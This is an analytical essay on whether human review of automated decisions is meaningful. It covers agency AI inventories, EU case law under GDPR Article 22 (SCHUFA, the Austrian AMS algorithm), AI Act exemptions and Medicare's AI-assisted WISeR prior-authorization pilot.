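Public inventories cannot show why an agency changed a label. Agencies write the entries themselves, offices fill them in differently, and the same change could reflect a corrected mistake, a real reduction in use or an attempt to avoid work before a deadline. The timing is also ambiguous, because OMB had told agencies to update their inventories to reflect the April deadline, so honest corrections would have appeared then too. The agency's internal determination, its usage logs and the date it switched a system off would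 be much better evidence.

The test of justification used for the earlier cases does not require proof of motive. The visa database passes the first step because DHS gave a reason that outsiders can examine, for instance by asking whether "advanced search" adequately describes a tool that uses facial recognition to detect fraud. CBP gave no reason for downgrading the traveller tool, so it has not met its burden of justification.

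### Audits and a wider waiver

Auditors can obtain documents that the public cannot, but they have mostly checked whether inventories were complete. In February 2025 the DHS inspector general reported that the department had initially left out 66 uses, including ICE's facial recognition system (Nextgov, *Law enforcement is the leading DHS use case for AI*). A year later GAO found that the January 2026 inventory contained the required information (EconoTimes, *GAO Finds Required Information in DHS AI Inventory; Oversight Questions Remain*, 2026). An inventory can pass such a check even if it labels uses incorrectly. *DHS’s AI Inventory Reveals the Limits of Federal AI Transparency Law* (Levinson-Waldman and Stafford, 2026) argues that DHS and ICE have not met even the administration's own minimal transparency standards.

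An audit of the Small Business Administration examined how the agency had classified an AI pilot. The agency hired Palantir in January 2026, for $300,000, to test a system for finding fraud in pandemic loans. Managers told the inspector general that this was not a high-impact use, although the model might flag loans as fraudulent. In September, FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (2026) reported that the inspector general disagreed. OMB's list of presumed high-impact uses expressly includes detecting fraud in government services, so the inspector general had the better reading. The pilot was also missing from the agency's AI inventory. The agency had no such inventory until March 2026, and officials told GAO that poor documentation and staff turnover prevented them from determining why.

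The agency accepted all six of the inspector general's recommendations, including one to improve how it identifies high-impact uses, but it did not decide to relabel the fraud model. Still, the audit provided a judgment on the label from someone outside the agency's management, which M-25-21 does not routinely require.

A DHS policy reported in October 2026 now lets the department's chief AI officer waive any requirement in its AI directive, including its bans on particular uses, according to FedScoop's *What’s new in Homeland Security’s updated AI policy* (2026). M-25-21 still binds the department, so the official could not waive OMB's seven practices without meeting OMB's conditions. But the directive's bans are the department's own policy, so the official can lift them alone.

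## European law on automated decisions: calling a decisive score preparatory

European law has also had to deal with the argument that AI only assists a human decision-maker. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. An organisation may still automate such a decision if a contract with the person requires it, the person explicitly consents, or EU or national law authorises it and protects the person's rights. In each case the person must be able to obtain human intervention, give their own view and contest the decision. These protections are only a minimum, so a national parliament can authorise more automation at any time if it provides them.

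The word "solely" in Article 22 gives organisations a reason to split one decision into two stages, in which a machine calculates a score and a person approves the outcome. If only the approval counts as the decision, a human has taken part and Article 22 does not apply, even if that person approves whatever the score suggests. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, point out that a mandatory sign-off makes someone a necessary part of the process "however routine" the approval is. Effective oversight also requires information, skill and authority, which a sign-off requirement does not provide. American agencies use a similar split to argue that an AI output is not "a principal basis" for a decision.

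The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) first interpreted Article 22 in December 2023 (Verfassungsblog, *To Score Is to Decide*, 2023), in a case about this kind of split.

### The SCHUFA ruling

SCHUFA is a private German company that sells credit scores to banks and other businesses. It places each person in a group with similar characteristics and predicts that they will repay their debts about as reliably as the group did. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (CJEU, 2023), a lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA to disclose the data it held on her and to erase some that she thought was wrong. SCHUFA gave her the score and a broad outline of its method, but withheld the individual factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

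She complained to the data protection commissioner of Hesse, who rejected her complaint in 2020, and she then went to the administrative court in Wiesbaden. That court asked the CJEU whether calculating a score could itself be an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The judges considered three conditions:

- **A decision:** The GDPR does not define the word, but its preamble states that a decision "may include a measure". The judges read this broadly enough to cover the result of a credit calculation.
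- **Solely automated processing:** Everyone agreed that SCHUFA's scoring was profiling, which means using personal data automatically to evaluate someone. The lender's staff did not affect this condition because the judges applied it to the score, not to the refusal of the loan.
- **A significant effect:** The Wiesbaden court had found that a bank refuses a loan in almost all cases when the score is too low.

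The score was therefore a decision in its own right, and the bank's final say could not take it outside Article 22.

The Court also reasoned that if the score were merely "a preparatory act", SCHUFA would not owe the applicant an explanation, because it would not have made an automated decision. The bank might owe her one, but generally could not provide it because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. The Court called this a risk of circumvention and a gap in legal protection. YL had faced a similar gap between the council and the company that ran her care home.

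The Court did not ask whether SCHUFA or the banks had divided the work in order to avoid the GDPR. It described Article 22 as a prohibition that applies whether or not anyone invokes it. The lawyer Boardman observes in *CJEU confirms preparatory acts can be automated individual decisions* that the duty to comply now falls on the credit agency as well as the lender. SCHUFA's scoring was therefore unlawful unless one of the exceptions covered it. The only possible basis for an exception was a German statute on scoring. The Wiesbaden court doubted that the statute was sufficient, because it regulated the use of scores but not their creation. The CJEU left that question to the Wiesbaden court.

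The ruling is less helpful on how strong the reliance has to be. The Wiesbaden court's question already assumed strong reliance, so the CJEU did not have to explain how to prove it. A high rate of refusals is good evidence of strong reliance but not conclusive, because a bank that carefully checked every application might still agree with an accurate score most of the time.

### Proving that a score was decisive

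German courts have since disagreed about how much an applicant must show. In April 2025 a court in Bayreuth presumed that a business that pays for a score relies on it decisively, unless proven otherwise (Gesetze Bayern, *Scoring als automatisierte Entscheidung im Einzelfall*, 2025). Two months later an appeal court in Nuremberg held that a score is not a decision if it is one criterion among several and the recipient has real discretion, and that a mere possibility of influence is not enough (Gesetze Bayern, 2025). Both rulings fit the CJEU's test, but the Bayreuth presumption is much more favourable to an applicant who cannot see the lender's files.

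On 21 October 2026 Germany's Federal Court of Justice adopted a presumption of its own. According to Hubrig's *Transparenz erst, wenn es wehtut* (2026), a critical commentary on the rulings, courts should presume that a score caused a refusal if the refusal came shortly after SCHUFA sent the score. Like the test of justification applied to the earlier cases, this presumption puts the burden on the side that has the records.

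The same rulings restricted the right to an explanation. An appeal court in Dresden had required SCHUFA to disclose the weighting of its criteria almost automatically. The Federal Court of Justice held that people can demand this detail only after a score has noticeably affected a contract, and it sent four cases back to Dresden, as ntv's *Auskunft über Schufa-Score* (2026) reported. Hubrig objects that people can no longer examine a score before they are refused a loan or a flat because of it. Her criticism is persuasive as policy, but the GDPR imposes the duty to explain only where there is an automated decision. Austria's Supreme Administrative Court, the Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2026), reads the right of access in the same way.

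### Sorting jobseekers in Austria

A public agency can divide a decision internally by having software produce a score and a caseworker make the decision. After the SCHUFA ruling, Hamburg's data protection commissioner compared AI systems that prepare decisions to credit agencies, according to DataGuidance's *Hamburg*. NEGZ's *Nach SCHUFA und AMS-Algorithmus* (2025), a German presentation on digital government, used the term "show-stopper" for Article 22's effect on AI in public administration. The leading case concerns Austria's public employment service, the AMS.

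Around 2015 Austrian unemployment was rising faster than the budget for helping people back into work, and officials debated how to target the money better, as Bachberger-Strolz, in *Profiling, Targeting, Algorithmen, künstliche Intelligenz*, recounts. From 2016 the AMS developed a statistical model called AMAS. The judgment in the Verwaltungsgerichtshof's *Ro 2021/04/0010-11* (2023) describes how caseworkers were to use it:

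1. The model took ten pieces of information: age group, sex, nationality group, education, health impairments, caring duties, occupation, work history, the regional job market and the length of the person's case at the AMS.
2. It calculated how likely the person was to be employed for a certain number of days within a set future period.
3. It used the result to place the person in a group with high, medium or low prospects.
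4. The caseworker discussed the result with the jobseeker and chose a plan of support. If the jobseeker disagreed with the caseworker's assessment, the caseworker had to record this in the plan.

The model did not account for motivation, addiction, debt or housing, so a caseworker could learn things in an interview that would change the assessment. A person's group determined which support measures and funds they could get, according to the trade news site PPC Land. In its 2019 letter *Beurteilung Arbeitsuchender mithilfe eines Algorithmus*, AMS told Austria's equal treatment ombudsman that it had already categorised people but had not yet treated anyone differently as a result.

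The AMS planned to make the system compulsory for caseworkers on 1 January 2021. In August 2020 the data protection authority banned it from that date unless the AMS could show a proper legal basis. The authority accepted that internal guidelines left the final decision to caseworkers, but objected that the guidelines did not bind the AMS and that some caseworkers might rely on the score alone. It also argued that shorter interviews could lead caseworkers to adopt the result routinely.

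The Federal Administrative Court lifted the ban that December. It held that Article 22 covers only decisions made without any human involvement, and it treated routine acceptance of the score as a separate problem of misuse. On this view, an agency could satisfy Article 22 by adding a caseworker to its procedures, however little time the caseworker had.

The Supreme Administrative Court waited for the SCHUFA ruling and overturned the lower court's judgment two weeks later, on 21 December 2023. It held that the AMAS score would itself be an automated decision if it largely determined a person's group. This applied even though a caseworker made the final decision, since the bank had also made the final decision in the SCHUFA case. Separating the score from the final decision only formally would not change this either. The judges accepted that training and instructions might stop caseworkers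 from relying exclusively on the score, but the score could still be decisive.

The judges sent the case back without finding that the AMS had breached Article 22, because the lower court had not established what other information caseworkers would use or how much weight they would give it. They also found that Austria's employment service law allowed the AMS to process this data for its ordinary work but contained no provision authorising automated decisions by AMAS. If the score turned out to be decisive, the AMS would need another legal basis that also protected jobseekers' rights.

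On 1 September 2025 the Federal Administrative Court again ruled for the AMS. According to Eurofound's *Austrian Court (BVwG) rules Public Employment Service (AMS) Algorithm Complies with GDPR* (2025), the main reason was that caseworkers kept full authority and could use additional information to override the result. PPC Land adds that the AMS had trained caseworkers to assess jobseekers independently, expressly allowed them to correct the score, and required a personal interview before every assessment. The court did not permit an ordinary appeal, though the data protection authority could still attempt an extraordinary one. The International's *AMS Wins Legal Battle Over Scrapped Job-Matching Tool* reports that the victory had little practical value because the AMS had had to delete the system's data in 2020 and the project had been scrapped.

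The interview and the power to correct the score do distinguish the process from nominal sign-off. But those reasons describe what caseworkers would have been able and expected to do, whereas the Supreme Administrative Court had asked how far the score would determine the result. The AMS never began compulsory use of the score, so nobody could check how often caseworkers moved someone to another group.

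Even a record of corrections could be misleading. Suppose caseworkers in one office assess 100 people before seeing the scores and disagree with the model about 30 of them, then change their minds about 28 after seeing the scores. In a second office, caseworkers agree with the model about 98 of 100 people from the start and keep their own view of the other two, so both offices would record two corrections.

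| | First office | Second office |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the model before seeing the score | 70 | 98 |
| Switched to the model's group afterwards | 28 | 0 |
| **Final result matches the model** | **98** | **98** |

Both offices report 98 per cent agreement with the score, but caseworkers who initially disagreed with it almost always switched to match it in the first office and never did in the second. An agency could measure how often this happens by asking caseworkers to record a provisional assessment for a sample of cases before they see the score. The switches might improve decisions if the model is more accurate than the caseworkers, but they would still show that the score was decisive.

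### Exemptions for preparatory tasks in the AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 regulates the system itself as well as the decision. It generally classes systems as "high-risk" if they are intended for uses listed in its Annex III, which include assessing creditworthiness, deciding on public benefits, recruitment, policing and migration. According to *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (Bauer, 2026), the Act requires that the people overseeing such a system be able to understand its limits, override its output and stop it, and that the organisation using it assign this job to trained staff with enough authority.

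Article 6(3) exempts a listed system if it meets one of four conditions and poses no significant risk of harm, for instance because it does not materially influence decisions. The examples in the table come from the Act's preamble, and the last column shows how an apparently minor task could still affect a decision.

| Condition | Example | How it could affect a decision |
|---|---|---|
| Performs a narrow procedural task | Sorting incoming documents into categories | The category determines how closely an official examines the case |
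| Improves the result of completed human work | Polishing the language of a finished document | The new wording changes the reasons for a decision |
| Detects patterns in past decisions, without replacing or influencing a human assessment unless a person reviews it properly | Checking whether a teacher's marks depart from an earlier pattern | Officials avoid unusual decisions that the system would flag |
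| Performs a preparatory task for an assessment | Indexing, searching or translating files | The search misses evidence that would have changed the outcome |

The provider decides whether an exemption applies. A provider is whoever develops the system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into use. In public administration the provider is often a company that wants to sell to an agency, and it has an obvious interest in offering a product with fewer legal duties. An agency that builds its own system decides for itself, much as American agencies do.

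Providers must document their reasoning before they release the system, register the system in an EU database and show the documents to regulators on request. The database section for policing and migration is closed to the public, so outsiders cannot check exemptions in two of the areas where people have most to lose. Regulators can overrule a provider and require it to comply, and they can fine a provider that misclassified its system to circumvent the Act. Proving that purpose would be difficult, for the same reasons as under the treaties with a "sole intention" test.

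The Act's four exemptions do not cover a listed system that profiles people, which is always high-risk, as ITPro's *European Commission opens public consultation on long-awaited draft for high-risk AI guidelines* explains. The Austrian judges had no doubt that AMAS was profiling. If its fairly simple statistics count as AI, a similar system for deciding who gets public support could not use the exemption for preparatory tasks, however much authority caseworkers had. The profiling rule is easier to apply than Article 22, because a regulator only has to see whether software evaluates people, not measure how much officials rely on it. The rule does not cover tools that translate an asylum interview or search a case file without evaluating anyone, although their mistakes could change the result.

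### The Commission's draft guidance

The European Commission published its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* on 19 May 2026. Bauer reports that, under the draft, adding a person to the process does not take a system out of the high-risk class if that person cannot in practice overturn the output. An analysis on Mondaq gives a stricter account, in which human involvement never affects classification because it does not change the system's purpose. Oversight is instead one of the duties that follow from the high-risk label.

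According to the law firm Freshfields, human involvement cannot by itself prevent the high-risk label, but its nature and degree may help a provider argue that the system performs only a limited or preparatory task under Article 6(3). A reviewer who reassesses each case might support that argument, while one with no power to overturn the output would not. Providers would therefore still have a reason to describe the human role generously.

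The draft also covers decisions split between several pieces of software. According to the law firm Cuatrecasas, the exemptions do not apply to a system that is part of a larger one whose joint outputs materially influence a decision about an individual. Suppose one tool extracts facts from benefit applications, a second compares them with other records, and a third sets the order in which officials see the cases. Under the draft, the provider would have to consider all three together, even if it described the first two as clerical. The same approach would make it harder to defend a tool like ICE's ELITE by describing only its extraction of addresses.

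Another firm, Addleshaw Goddard, notes that the Commission wants all the exemptions read narrowly, because they limit rules that protect fundamental rights. But the guidelines will not bind courts, even once final. The consultation closed on 23 June 2026, according to Gowling WLG, and the newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded gave the end of the year as the target for adoption.

### The digital omnibus

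In November 2025 the Commission proposed a "digital omnibus", a package of amendments meant to simplify the EU's digital laws. Its changes to the AI Act took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the duties for most high-risk systems were due to begin. According to Bauer, the duties for the uses listed in Annex III now start on 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products, such as machinery, on 2 August 2028. In December 2026, therefore, an agency that uses AI to assess benefit claims does not yet have to meet the Act's requirements for human oversight, though Article 22 of the GDPR still applies.

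The best argument for the delay is that providers did not know what the rules required. The Commission published its draft guidance on classification only 75 days before the original deadline, and the technical standards that would help companies comply were also late. Companies that had to guess might have spent money on the wrong safeguards or labelled everything high-risk to be safe. The argument against it is that people affected by these systems must wait another 16 months for protections the EU had promised, partly because the Commission was late. Bauer notes that contracts will have to settle in the meantime whether human oversight is real, but this is little help to benefit claimants, who are not party to the contract between an agency and its supplier.

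The postponement was an open change to the law, with a public reason and a new date. A less visible change in the original proposal would have ended the duty to register systems that providers had exempted under Article 6(3), such as those that only sort documents. Without registration, outsiders would have little chance of discovering a wrongful exemption. The duty appears to have survived. The day after the amendments took effect, Secure Privacy (2026), a company that sells compliance software, wrote that an exemption still requires a documented assessment and a public database entry.

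The proposed changes to the GDPR are in a separate bill, and there is no sign that it had become law by early December 2026. The Commission's text would turn Article 22 from a right not to be subject to automated decisions into a list of conditions under which organisations may make them. It would also let a company treat an automated decision as necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it. The argument for this change is legal certainty. A person could in theory process almost any loan application, so a strict reading of "necessary" would leave the contract exception covering very little. The main objection is that companies could automate many more decisions without consent, leaving customers to seek human intervention after a refusal.

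The contract exception matters less for public functions, since an agency that decides on benefits or taxes normally needs a statute to authorise full automation. The Commission's text would keep the word "solely" and leave "decision" undefined, so courts would still have to work out when a score has determined the outcome before an official sees the case.

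## Medicare prior authorization: AI contractors and the clinician's signature

Austria's employment service never made its caseworkers use the scoring system, so nobody could observe how they would have treated the scores. A similar arrangement can now be observed in an American pilot. Since 1 January 2026, private technology companies have used AI to review requests for certain treatments under Medicare, the federal health insurance programme for people aged 65 and over and some younger people with disabilities. Their software may approve a request, but a licensed clinician has to review every refusal. Officials wrote this rule themselves, and nothing so far shows that they set up the pilot to get around it.

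Under prior authorization, a doctor asks the insurer to confirm that it will pay for a treatment before providing it. Private insurers routinely require this, including in the Medicare Advantage plans that people can choose instead of traditional Medicare. Traditional Medicare has rarely required it, according to *Examining the Potential Impact of Medicare’s New WISeR Model* (2026), an analysis by the health policy research group KFF. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, is piloting prior authorization through the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) model. The pilot covers Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington and will run until the end of 2031. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, cites an estimate that it could affect up to 6.4 million people.

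CMS's *Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) Model Request for Applications (RFA)* (2025) lists the treatments CMS planned to include, among them steroid injections for back pain, implanted nerve stimulators, neck fusion surgery, knee arthroscopy for osteoarthritis and skin substitutes for chronic wounds. CMS looked for costly or overused treatments with published coverage criteria, and tried to leave out any that would be dangerous to delay. In April 2026 it postponed including two of the listed treatments, deep brain stimulation and a procedure for narrowing of the spine, according to Georgetown CHIR's *CMS’s WISeR Model Faces Potential Repeal Following GAO Determination*.

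According to Courthouse News, Genzeon reviews requests in New Jersey, Innovaccer in Ohio, Virtix Health in Washington and Zyter in Arizona, while Cohere Health and Humata Health cover Oklahoma and Texas. Private firms called Medicare Administrative Contractors already processed Medicare's claims and checked some of them for medical need, so these six companies did not replace civil servants. WISeR added a check before treatment, encouraged the use of AI, and tied the reviewers' pay to the spending they prevent.

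### From request to appeal

Suppose a doctor in New Jersey wants to give a patient a steroid injection for back pain. CMS's *WISeR Participant Guide* (2026) and the request for applications describe the process:

1. The doctor's office sends the request and medical records to Genzeon, either directly or through the administrative contractor.
2. Genzeon checks that the request is complete. It can dismiss one that lacks basic details, such as a valid Medicare number, without considering whether the patient needs the treatment.
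3. Genzeon uses software to compare the records with Medicare's coverage criteria. The software may approve the request, and the approval lasts for 120 days.
4. If the request seems to fail, a clinician reviews it and confirms that it does not meet the criteria. CMS expects an answer within three days, or two if waiting could endanger the patient's life or health.
5. After a refusal, the doctor can resubmit the request any number of times and ask to discuss it with a company clinician who knows the specialty.
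6. The doctor can also give the injection anyway and bill Medicare. The administrative contractor then denies the claim without another medical review, and the doctor or patient can appeal.

A doctor may skip prior authorization. In that case the administrative contractor holds the bill after the treatment, and Genzeon reviews it before Medicare pays.

| Decision | Who makes it | Who employs that person | What CMS can see |
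|---|---|---|---|
| Approval | Software or a reviewer | The WISeR company | Totals, response times and the cases it audits |
| Refusal | A licensed clinician | The WISeR company | The same, plus resubmissions and reversals |
| Denial of a bill after a refusal | The administrative contractor, following the refusal | The administrative contractor | The claim and the denial |
| First appeal | A reviewer | The administrative contractor | The result |

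A CMS fact sheet confirms that the clinicians who review refusals work for the companies. Under Medicare's general rules, contractors also decide second-level appeals. The first public employee to decide the patient's case is therefore an adjudicator at the third level.

The patient cannot appeal the refusal itself. She must first receive a written warning that Medicare will probably not pay for the treatment, have the treatment anyway, and then contest the denied bill. If she cannot risk the cost, her only option is to have the request resubmitted to the same company.

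CMS planned to collect data on how many requests each company approved and refused, how long decisions took, and how often the company reversed itself. It also audits decisions against the coverage criteria. The measures it listed do not include how long clinicians spend on a file or how often they disagree with the software. A company could answer within three days, and pass an audit if most of its refusals were correct, while its clinicians read very little.

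### Paying companies for refusals

For each refusal that stands, CMS starts with the average amount Medicare spends on that treatment in the area. It subtracts the share of claims that the administrative contractors were already denying as medically unnecessary in 2025, since WISeR did not produce those savings. The company receives 25 per cent of the rest, multiplied by 100, 95 or 90 per cent depending on its quality score. For a treatment that costs $10,000, with an earlier denial rate of 3 per cent, the payment is:

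- With the best quality score: $10,000 × 0.97 × 0.25 × 1.00 = $2,425
- With the worst: $10,000 × 0.97 × 0.25 × 0.90 = $2,182.50

Companies earn nothing for an approval. Critics, including EFF, usually say that companies can keep up to 20 per cent of the savings, but CMS's current guide gives 25 per cent before the adjustments. The 20 per cent figure may reflect the original terms, since CMS amended the payment method in December 2025.

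The quality adjustment is weak compared with the reward for refusing. In this example, a company with 100 lasting refusals and the best score would earn $242,500. If its score fell to the lowest band, it would need only 112 lasting refusals to earn more. CMS's *WISeR Model Payment Methodology* lists stronger sanctions, including withholding all payment and removing a company from the pilot. These may deter bad practice better than a 5 or 10 per cent reduction, if CMS detects the bad practice and is willing to impose them.

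Other terms do discourage careless refusals. A company gets one payment per patient for a given treatment, however many times it refuses, and it pays to review every resubmission. It earns nothing if it later approves the request within 120 days, and it must return the money if Medicare pays after an appeal. But taking back a payment only cancels the gain from a wrongful refusal, and it happens only if someone contests the refusal. If a company refuses a request because the paperwork is inadequate and the doctor's office gives up, that refusal appears to qualify for payment, although the patient may have needed the treatment.

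Hesse's traffic decree forbids a speed camera supplier's pay from depending on results, even though a public employee decides each case. WISeR ties the company's pay to results and also lets the company's own employee decide. Kevin Mehta, a health technology consultant quoted in Think Global Health's *AI-Driven Pilot Program Delays Access to Care for Americans*, called this "a structurally biased compensation design". The description is fair, but how strongly the bias affects individual clinicians would depend partly on whether the companies pay or promote them according to their refusals.

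### CMS's case for the pilot

The doctor who requests a treatment has a financial interest too. Traditional Medicare pays for each service, so a doctor earns more by providing more. Yaver (2026) strongly criticizes WISeR in *Fraud Prevention or Administrative Burden?* but acknowledges that paying this way can encourage unnecessary care. Unnecessary surgery also harms patients, particularly when it is invasive.

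CMS cites estimates that waste accounts for about a quarter of all American health spending. The same document includes a narrower estimate, more relevant to the pilot, from Medicare's advisory commission: traditional Medicare spent between $1.9 billion and $5.8 billion on low-value services in 2022. That is well under one per cent of the $1.03 trillion that Medicare as a whole spent the following year. The sum is still large enough to justify some checks, but the case for them rests more on particular treatments than on the broad estimates of waste.

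CMS has better evidence that prior authorization reduces spending. After it began requiring prior authorization for some outpatient procedures, including eyelid surgery and vein treatment, Medicare's half-yearly spending on them fell from $51 million in late 2019 to $35 million in late 2023. An earlier programme for repeated ambulance journeys cut spending without an increase in deaths, hospital admissions or emergency visits. Neither result shows what happens when AI reviewers earn a share of the savings, which is the new part of WISeR.

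The agency also plans to exempt reliable doctors from the extra work. Starting in July 2026, a doctor who submits at least ten requests and has 90 per cent of them approved can become exempt for a year or more. This limits the companies' opportunities to refuse, since they earn nothing by refusing an exempt doctor. But each company uses its own approvals to calculate which doctors qualify.

### The first eleven months

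Use of the targeted treatments fell quickly, according to a study by researchers at Brown University and the University of Minnesota that was announced in *Medicare’s prior-authorization pilot led to an immediate drop in use of services* (Brown University School of Public Health, 2026). *Prior authorization program decreased utilization of low value care* (Levin-Scherz, 2026) reports that in the first six months, steroid injections fell by about 15 per cent and other targeted treatments by about 20 per cent, relative to other states. Use of untargeted treatments did not change significantly, which makes it more likely that WISeR caused the drop. The data also included patients outside Medicare, so the fall among Medicare patients may have been larger.

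CMS could cite this as a success, but the study measured how much treatment people received, not whether they needed it. The drop could include useless injections that doctors stopped giving, useful ones that the companies refused, and treatments that patients were still waiting for.

EFF sued CMS in March 2026 for records of the pilot. *New Records Reveal Problems with Medicare's AI Prior Authorization Experiment* (Cohen, 2026) reports that two companies refused more than 20,000 requests in the first three months, and that one of them, Virtix, refused more requests than it approved. High refusal rates don't prove error, because CMS chose treatments it believed doctors overused, and some requests lacked the right documents. Successful appeals would be better evidence, but the records EFF describes don't include appeal results. Even appeal results would understate the errors, because patients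 must have the treatment before they can appeal.

CMS itself was worried within weeks. Hanson, in *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings*, describes letters it sent to four of the six companies:

- **New Jersey:** On 6 February CMS told Genzeon that 459 cases were awaiting a decision letter, some for 23 days.
- **Arizona:** On 27 February CMS wrote to Zyter after learning that it had sent no decision letters to doctors or patients.
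- **Washington:** On 17 March CMS raised complaints about blank or incomplete letters from Virtix and "denial patterns that raise questions" about whether it was following the rules.
- **Ohio:** Innovaccer missed an extended deadline for opening its online portal. CMS demanded a plan to correct this and threatened to withhold payment.

Genzeon accepted responsibility and said it had fixed most of the causes. Zyter blamed technical problems during a rushed start and said they had not affected its clinical reviews. The letters show that CMS was supervising the companies, but not how many patients went without necessary care.

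Doctors gave more direct accounts of harm. In one report that EFF obtained, a request had gone unanswered for 83 days. Doctors in Ohio described patients crying in pain while they waited. In an April survey of 16 hospitals in Washington, approval alone was taking four to eight weeks for procedures that had once been completed in about two weeks. A New Jersey doctor told KFF Health News that one patient had gone to hospital for more expensive care before the approval arrived (Tahir, 2026, *Medicare’s AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays*). These accounts come from people with complaints and cannot show how common such harm was, but CMS's own letters support the claims about delays.

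The delays also expose a gap in the human-decision rule, which applies only when a company refuses a request. No clinician has to look at a request that the company dismisses or leaves unanswered, though the effect on a patient in pain may be the same. The companies earn nothing from dismissals or delays, so the payment formula does not explain the backlogs. The rushed launch is a more likely cause. About a month before the launch, Innovaccer warned CMS that its software was unfinished and that it would automatically approve every request until the software was ready. The rule allows approval without human review.

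### What a signature can amount to

Doctors at a private insurer have shown how little a required signature can involve. In March 2023 the news organisation ProPublica reported on a system that Cigna, a large American health insurer, called PxDx. The system flagged claims in which the treatment did not match a diagnosis on Cigna's list. Cigna's doctors then signed the denials in batches, without opening the patients' files. Over two months in 2022 they rejected more than 300,000 claims in this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each:

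300,000 × 1.2 seconds = 360,000 seconds, or 100 hours

Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete. It said that PxDx sped up payment for common, inexpensive procedures and matched codes without using AI. It added that the review took place after treatment, so it did not deny anyone care. The timing is a real difference from WISeR, where refusals come before treatment, but a patient whose claim Cigna rejected could still receive the bill. In its reply, Cigna did not explain what the doctors' approval added. If the system only matched codes, the result was settled before a doctor saw it. The case also shows that even fairly simple software can make a doctor's signature a formality.

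Patients sued Cigna in California that July. In March 2025 a federal judge dismissed some of their claims and let others proceed. Under the insurance plan, a medical director had to decide whether treatment was necessary, and the judge accepted, at that early stage, that a doctor's sign-off on a computer's result might not meet that requirement. He did not rule on whether Cigna had wrongly denied the claims.

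Several states have since written the doctor's role into law. California's Physicians Make Decisions Act, in force since January 2025, requires a licensed physician or another competent health professional to make any denial based on medical necessity. A 2025 Texas law prohibits automated systems from making such denials "wholly or partly". Arizona's law, in force since July 2026, requires a medical director to review each denial individually and use independent medical judgment, without relying solely on a recommendation from any other source.

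Arizona's wording most directly addresses what happened at Cigna, because a doctor who signs 50 denials at once has not reviewed them individually. It would still be hard to enforce without records of what the doctor opened and for how long. These laws regulate private insurance, so they probably do not bind WISeR's companies, which act for a federal programme. An Arizonan with private insurance may therefore have a statutory right to a doctor's independent judgment, while one in traditional Medicare relies on CMS to enforce its agreement with Zyter.

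That agreement is better than the arrangement in the British care home case in one respect, because the duty of human review still applies when a contractor does the work. It is less clear how much the clinician decides. CMS asks the clinician to conduct a medical review and to "confirm" that the request fails, but a clinician who starts from the software's negative result may look for reasons to agree with it. The clinician could then hold the formal role without most of its power, like the Alabama road commissioners.

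CMS cannot tell from the number of refusals which kind of review took place. Reviewing 20,000 refusals at ten minutes each would take about 3,300 hours, the work of six or seven full-time clinicians for three months. At Cigna's pace, one clinician could sign them all in less than seven hours. CMS could find out which happened by collecting staffing figures and logs of when each clinician opened and closed a file. It could also have clinicians assess a sample of requests before seeing the software's result, as with Austria's caseworkers.

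### The notice that GAO called a rule

CMS created WISeR through a document it called a notice. Under the Congressional Review Act, an agency must send a new rule to Congress before it takes effect, and Congress can then vote to repeal it. CMS did not send the notice to Congress, and four Democratic senators asked GAO whether CMS should have, according to the Senate Finance Committee (2026).

GAO's *U.S. Department of Health and Human Services* (12 May 2026) concluded that the notice was a rule because it affected the rights and obligations of doctors and patients. GAO also found that the notice "effectively transfers decision-making authority" over certain claims to the companies. WISeR leaves Medicare's coverage criteria unchanged, as CMS says, but it changes who applies them, when, and what the reviewer gains from a refusal. An agency that files such a change under a label with fewer duties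 has reclassified it, whatever its reason.

GAO's decision did not stop the pilot, but it allowed Congress to vote on repealing it. Democrats introduced repeal resolutions in both chambers a week later, as Fierce Healthcare's *House and Senate Democrats move to overturn CMS’ WISeR* reported. In July the Senate voted 46–50, along party lines, against taking one up. The Republican-led House Appropriations Committee had also opposed the pilot, approving a spending bill in June that would bar federal money for WISeR or any similar programme in traditional Medicare. That bill stalled, and Congress passed a temporary spending law that let the pilot continue.

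EFF's lawsuit seeks only records and does not ask the court to halt the pilot, as Crowell & Moring's *WISeR Under Scrutiny* notes. The temporary spending law expires on 11 December 2026, so the next spending bill could end the pilot before its first year is over. CMS has kept the option of adding companies, regions and treatments. A June 2025 planning document that EFF obtained considers services that may need faster decisions, including cancer treatment and air ambulances. A backlog like New Jersey's would be far more dangerous for patients who need these services.

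## Testing a model floor on human authority against each route

The Medicare pilot's rule on refusals is a minimum safeguard with no reference level. The clause below adds one. It is an invented illustration, written to test how each route would work against a true floor:

> 1. For each public function listed in the schedule, the share of decisions that an agency makes under human authority in any year may not fall below its share in 2026.
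> 2. An agency makes a decision under human authority when one of its officials approves it.
> 3. The public auditor checks a sample of each agency's decisions every year and may order the agency to decide a case again.

The clause covers decisions in the listed functions, such as granting or stopping a benefit. It binds agencies, uses officials' approvals as a proxy for human authority, takes the 2026 level as its baseline and relies on the auditor for enforcement. Because it protects a share of decisions, it does not weaken as the number of cases grows. The definition of human authority is deliberately crude because approvals are what agencies can most easily record.

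### New York's LOADinG Act

New York has come close to such a rule. In December 2024, Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Legislative Oversight of Automated Decision-Making in Government Act, or LOADinG Act. It would have prohibited state agencies, and anyone acting for them, from using automated systems to deliver public benefits without "continued and operational meaningful human review". The reviewers would have had to understand the system and have authority to change its decisions. Lawmakers repealed these provisions before they took effect, and the text of a 2025 State Senate amendment shows them as deletions.

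The Manhattan Institute, a think tank that opposes the law, reports in its history *New York's LOADinG Act* that lawmakers restored part of the human-review requirement in December 2025 and repealed it again in February 2026. Neither version bound an agency. Because a legislature can openly repeal an ordinary statute, a better definition would not have prevented repeal.

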